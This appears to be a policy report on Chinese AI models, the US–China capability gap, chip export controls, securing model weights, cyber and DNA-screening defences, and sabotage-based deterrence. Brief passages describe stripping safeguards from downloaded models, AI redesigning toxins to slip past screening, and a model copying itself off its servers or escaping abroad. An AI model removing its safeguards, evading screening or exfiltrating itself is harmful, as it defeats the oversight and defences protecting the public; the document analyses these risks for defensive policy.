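The limits could later cover a large share of new models. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) confirms that the draft does not cover access through APIs, so foreigners could still use such models as services if Beijing refused licences to publish them. Misuse would be easier to stop if the models were available only as services.

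Closing Chinese models would reduce the risk from hackers but increase the risk from the Chinese government. Foreign customers would be sending their data to a provider bound by China's 2017 intelligence law, a danger that Samm Sacks thinks open weights avoid.

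## Whether a lead, chip controls or defences protect a country

Foreign governments cannot decide whether Moonshot publishes its next model or how carefully it tests the model first. Even without China's cooperation, though, they can try to stay ahead of Chinese developers, keep advanced chips from them, guard their own models against theft, and make their hospitals and banks harder to attack.

### How large the lead is

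Most published estimates of the lead compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is close to comparing China with the United States, because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, but it leaves out closed Chinese models such as Alibaba's flagship.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index and uses it to measure how far the best open model trails the best model of any kind. Averaged over each day from January to late May 2026, the gap was four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The test is generous to open models, because it counts one as having caught up with an earlier best model if it scores higher in at least 5% of random resamplings of the scores. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the gap is six months.

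UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models from four months earlier. On simulated company networks, where an attack takes dozens of steps, it matched a model almost seven months older. The institute trusts the second result less because there were fewer networks than short tasks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking at six to seven months, using Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

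| What the testers measured | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, January to May 2026 | The best on each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| An index of hacking benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they rely on different tests. Epoch AI's hacking index draws on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can build exploits, and a model can be good at general programming without being good at building exploits. Developers can also train their models to do well on well-known public benchmarks. Epoch AI cites evidence that open models do worse on private benchmarks, and an analysis on an internet forum about AI risk found that public benchmarks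 understate the gap by almost a factor of two. American companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, so Epoch AI cannot score them. The true lead is therefore probably longer than four months.

The gap is also uneven, because abilities arrive in jumps. In April 2026, UK AISI measured some of its largest ever jumps in hacking ability, in Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will make the same jumps. If the gap stayed at six or seven months, an open model would match those two late in 2026.

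### What a few months can buy

The Firefox browser shows what defenders can do with a head start. According to Anthropic, its Opus 4.6 model found 22 security flaws in Firefox in February 2026. Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview then found 271 more, which Mozilla fixed in a single release. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined.

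GLM-5.2 came out in June and was the first open model that UK AISI found comparable to Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. Mozilla therefore had about four months to fix the vulnerabilities Opus 4.6 could find before anyone could download a similar model and strip its safeguards. Mozilla's users in every country benefited, including those in China.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the team's results equally to a better model and to improved methods for directing the models and filtering out false reports. A software maker that gets access to a better model late will also learn these methods late.

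People are also finding flaws faster in software other than Firefox. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a spike in disclosed software flaws after Mythos appeared. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak have used frontier models to find and fix flaws in other organisations' software. The developer who writes the blog jyn.dev thinks these programmes have done a lot of good, but that almost anyone with some savings can now run a smaller version of GLM-5.3 day and night to attack others.

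A fix protects only the people who have installed it. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The published fix shows an attacker where to look, so the last few days before users update can be the most dangerous. Mozilla can shorten that time by sending out updates sooner, but a hospital with old equipment often can't shorten it. Papadatos, who opposes the open release of dangerous abilities, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

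A developer can also give defenders time by delaying a model's wider release. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 gave selected security partners two weeks with the model. Two weeks is enough time to warn people about the worst flaws, but not to repeat what Mozilla did.

Governments can also waste a lead. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. Axios reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure the risk were slowing preparations.

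The time gained from a lead is less useful against other dangers. Months of warning about a new pathogen might let a country stockpile masks or start on a vaccine, but it can't immunize people as easily as Mozilla can patch a browser. A lead also does not protect a country from its own developers.

### What American chip controls have done

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Scott Alexander used projections in which the United States would add about ten times as much computing power as China in 2026, assuming the usual amount of chip smuggling.

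When the journalists Lily Ottinger and Kai Williams toured Chinese AI laboratories in May 2026, nearly every researcher told them that their company lacked computing power (Uren, 2026, *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks*). This is not strong evidence by itself, because AI researchers everywhere want more computing power. But Graylin and colleagues, who attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, heard that chips made by Huawei, China's leading supplier, were about two generations behind the best foreign ones.

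Huawei tries to make up for this by linking as many as 8,192 chips into one system. That helps with training but does much less to lower the cost of answering customers' questions. Chinese engineers also have to adapt their models to Huawei's chips, which takes time. For frontier training, Chinese developers still rely largely on Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, which they use through partners abroad.

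People who favour the controls cite projections from Congress that China will not make chips equal to Nvidia's H200, an older product, until 2028. Critics reply that a later American president could drop the controls, while China will keep its workarounds permanently. Graylin, who partly agrees with both sides, thinks the controls hamper China and that nobody at the frontier is getting around them without difficulty, but that tightening them further will achieve less as China adapts.

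The estimates of the lead do not show how much chip controls slow China, because nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have built with unlimited chips. The gap between open and closed models has stayed at a few months for years, which could mean that the controls do little or that China would have caught up without them.

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Until recently, Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best American chips could apparently still rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as a result. In October, the Institute for Progress estimated that remote access would supply about 24% of China's computing power by the end of 2026 and 31% a year later, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote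 access to AI chips*.

On 16 November the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim rule against this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The rule can also apply to chips already in place if the data centre starts using them this way. It also covers middlemen who train or provide models for Chinese companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, with an exemption for companies based in the United States.

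The rule's limit is 12 million units of total processing performance. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates that to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, and VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Both can be right, since each of the newer chips does more than twice as much work.

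Running for three months at 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a little over half of what Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to train its December 2025 model, V3.2. The largest Chinese training run known by October 2026 used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, which would take the same chips more than two years. The limit is therefore high enough for experiments and modest models but too low for a new frontier model. Data centres that share their work count as one, but a company could apparently serve its customers by renting smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected ones.

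The rule's effect on the lead is probably modest. If it removed the whole 24% and China replaced none of it, a tenfold American advantage would become about thirteenfold. If each doubling of the advantage adds the same amount of time, as in the earlier estimate for safety rules, the lead would grow by about 12%, or three to five weeks on a lead of six to nine months. The effect on the best Chinese models could be larger, because developers train them on the rented chips.

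The new rule may be difficult to enforce. BIS had previously advised that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power, and had asked Congress for a law on remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this to mean that BIS thought it needed new powers, which might help anyone who challenges the rule. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already banned such rentals. According to its announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the new rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), had never seen a BIS rule written outside the agency.

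Smuggling can also weaken chip controls. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, criticised the Commerce Department for acting too slowly against the company. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Chip controls thus depend on a government that also wants trade deals with China.

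Outsiders cannot easily tell how a developer got its chips. According to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group built their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. Even if he is right, the companies may have rented the chips abroad instead of smuggling them.

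### Whether chip controls reduce safety testing

Supporters of chip controls think slower Chinese progress makes everyone safer, because defenders have more time and fewer developers can build a dangerous system. Several people Graylin met in Shanghai argued that the controls make AI less safe, because a laboratory short of computing power is more likely to cut corners. They said that if the United States really cared about safety, it would let China have more chips.

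Both sides rely mostly on reasoning. Neither Graylin nor the people he quotes give figures for how much computing power any Chinese company uses for safety tests, or would use if it had more. The people making the argument also want the chips for other reasons.

Testing for dangerous abilities is also fairly cheap. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt to break into a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at advertised prices. A hundred attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost about $4,600, which a developer that can afford to train the model can also afford. Some safety work, such as training a model repeatedly to see which safeguards last, needs much more computing power, and a shortage could hold it back. Adapting models to Huawei's chips also takes up engineers' time that could otherwise go to safety.

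Plentiful computing power does not seem to make a developer careful. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the American company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train Grok 4 in 2025, some 25 times as many as the largest known Chinese run. Yet xAI scored below the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety index. Graylin himself found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as complying with rules, which suggests they would use most of any extra chips for something else.

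The case for slowing China is somewhat better supported, but only for dangers that depend on the most capable models. Chip controls would do little to stop a hacker who already has GLM-5.3. They could also backfire by making Beijing less willing to share warnings about accidents. That effect is hard to measure, but it was a real concern after Beijing condemned the November rule.

### Stolen weights and copied answers

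Someone who steals a closed model's weights can get around its safeguards as easily as someone who downloads an open model. Securing the weights is therefore part of making a country's own AI safe, as well as a way to keep a lead.

In 2024 RAND researchers listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the building, and described five levels of security. The highest level is meant to stop the most capable states even when they make the theft a top priority. The researchers thought companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

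Because model weights are large, limiting how much data servers can send out is a simple and useful precaution against theft. Kimi K3's weights would fill about 1.4 terabytes. If the servers holding a model of that size could send out only 10 gigabytes a day in total, a thief would need about 140 days to copy the weights over the network. The same limit would slow a model that tried to copy itself to another computer, but it would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

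Limits on outgoing data do not prevent distillation. Uren notes that American companies tend to complain about distillation after it has happened. A proposed American law, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would let these companies share information about distillation without breaking competition law. Uren expects this sharing to disrupt at least some campaigns.

Nobody knows how much this would lengthen the lead. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind American models at building exploits. American safeguards may have kept the most useful hacking answers out of the material Moonshot could copy, though weaker training could produce the same result. If the safeguards explain the gap, then safeguards at home also limit what a rival can learn.

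### Defences and their gaps

AI can help defenders even when they don't have the best model. For example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. But an organisation also needs to know what threats to expect, and The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for checking frontier models' cyber risks does not seem to cover open models.

DNA screening is a defence against biological misuse. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic code will usually need to order DNA. The supplier can compare the order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Screening works the same way whether the customer got advice from Claude, DeepSeek or a textbook.

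Screening of DNA orders also has to keep up with AI. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. This defence is also partly a weakest-link problem, because a buyer can look for a supplier that does not screen. A government with its own laboratories can avoid screening by making its own DNA.

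Limits on Chinese models in sensitive systems address the risks of espionage and influence. Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025. Such a ban harms businesses much less than a general one, because start-ups can still use the models. When Bessent raised the possibility of adding Chinese AI companies to the Entity List, 76 companies published a letter supporting open-weight models. For agents that handle sensitive data, requiring every model to pass a hijacking test would be even better, since CAISI found that one Chinese model can be much more secure than another.

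| Measure | An agent that escapes abroad | Misuse | Use by a foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lead | Time to fix the flaws it would use | Time to fix flaws | Stronger forces and cyber defences |
| Chip controls | Fewer and weaker agents | Little effect on published models | Less computing power for its army and spies |
| Secure weights | Help only at home, by containing the country's own models | Thieves can't remove the safeguards | The state has to build its own model |
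| Faster patching | Fewer ways in | Fewer ways in | Fewer ways in, though spies may know secret flaws |
| DNA screening | Might block an order | Stops many buyers | Little effect |
| Limits on Chinese models | Little effect | Little effect | Fewer chances to spy or influence |

None of these measures stops a foreign government from using AI to repress its own people or prevents the use of AI in war, though a lead or chip controls may make a rival's army weaker. They also would not reliably contain an escaped system far more capable than the defenders' own, because such a system could find flaws the defenders had missed.

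### Deterrence by sabotage

A government that fears such a system might threaten to stop a rival from building it. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other would destroy it in return. Hendrycks is the director of the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

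They argue that a rival that built superintelligence could use it to dominate other countries, or could lose control of it and put people everywhere at risk. Other countries would therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project, and AI projects are easy to sabotage because they depend on large data centres with exposed supplies of power and cooling. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to try for superintelligence alone. The three authors think this already describes the situation between the major powers.

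The sabotage could start with spying and secret cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then escalate to open attacks on power supplies and finally on data centres. To make mistakes less likely, Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to agree on what would provoke each step, build data centres away from cities, and allow inspections.

Sabotage would address dangerous AI abroad before it is built, which no patch can do. But China could also sabotage American data centres, so an American government that accepted this reasoning could not safely use its lead to race for superintelligence.

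One objection is that governments may not see the danger in time. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in 2025 that progress might come from better algorithms, which satellites can't photograph. A government could then miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that deterrence does not need perfect information, and that spies can learn a lot from companies with many employees and poor security. This reply is fairly convincing for today's companies, but it would be weaker if they took RAND's advice about security. Better security would protect their model weights but also make their rivals more nervous.

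There is also no obvious point at which to act, because AI improves gradually, whereas a nuclear test is unmistakable. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at AI that carries out AI research by itself. TC260, the Chinese standards committee, already sees AI beginning to help build better AI, and governments could draw the line at different points between that early help and fully automated research.

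Sabotage may also gain too little time. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so a spoiled run might set them back only days, and they could spread later runs over several sites. Supporters can answer that repeated attacks would add up and that the attacker could escalate. But the more damage an attack does, the more likely it is to start a war. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power, so the other side may doubt that anyone would do it. Threats of secret cyberattacks are the most believable, but those attacks are also the easiest to recover from.

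Hendrycks and his co-authors can fairly say that an unrestrained race would be dangerous too. But the threat works best if each government can check what the other is building, and governments that could do that would already have much of what they need for an agreement. The threat is also useless against models that are already public.
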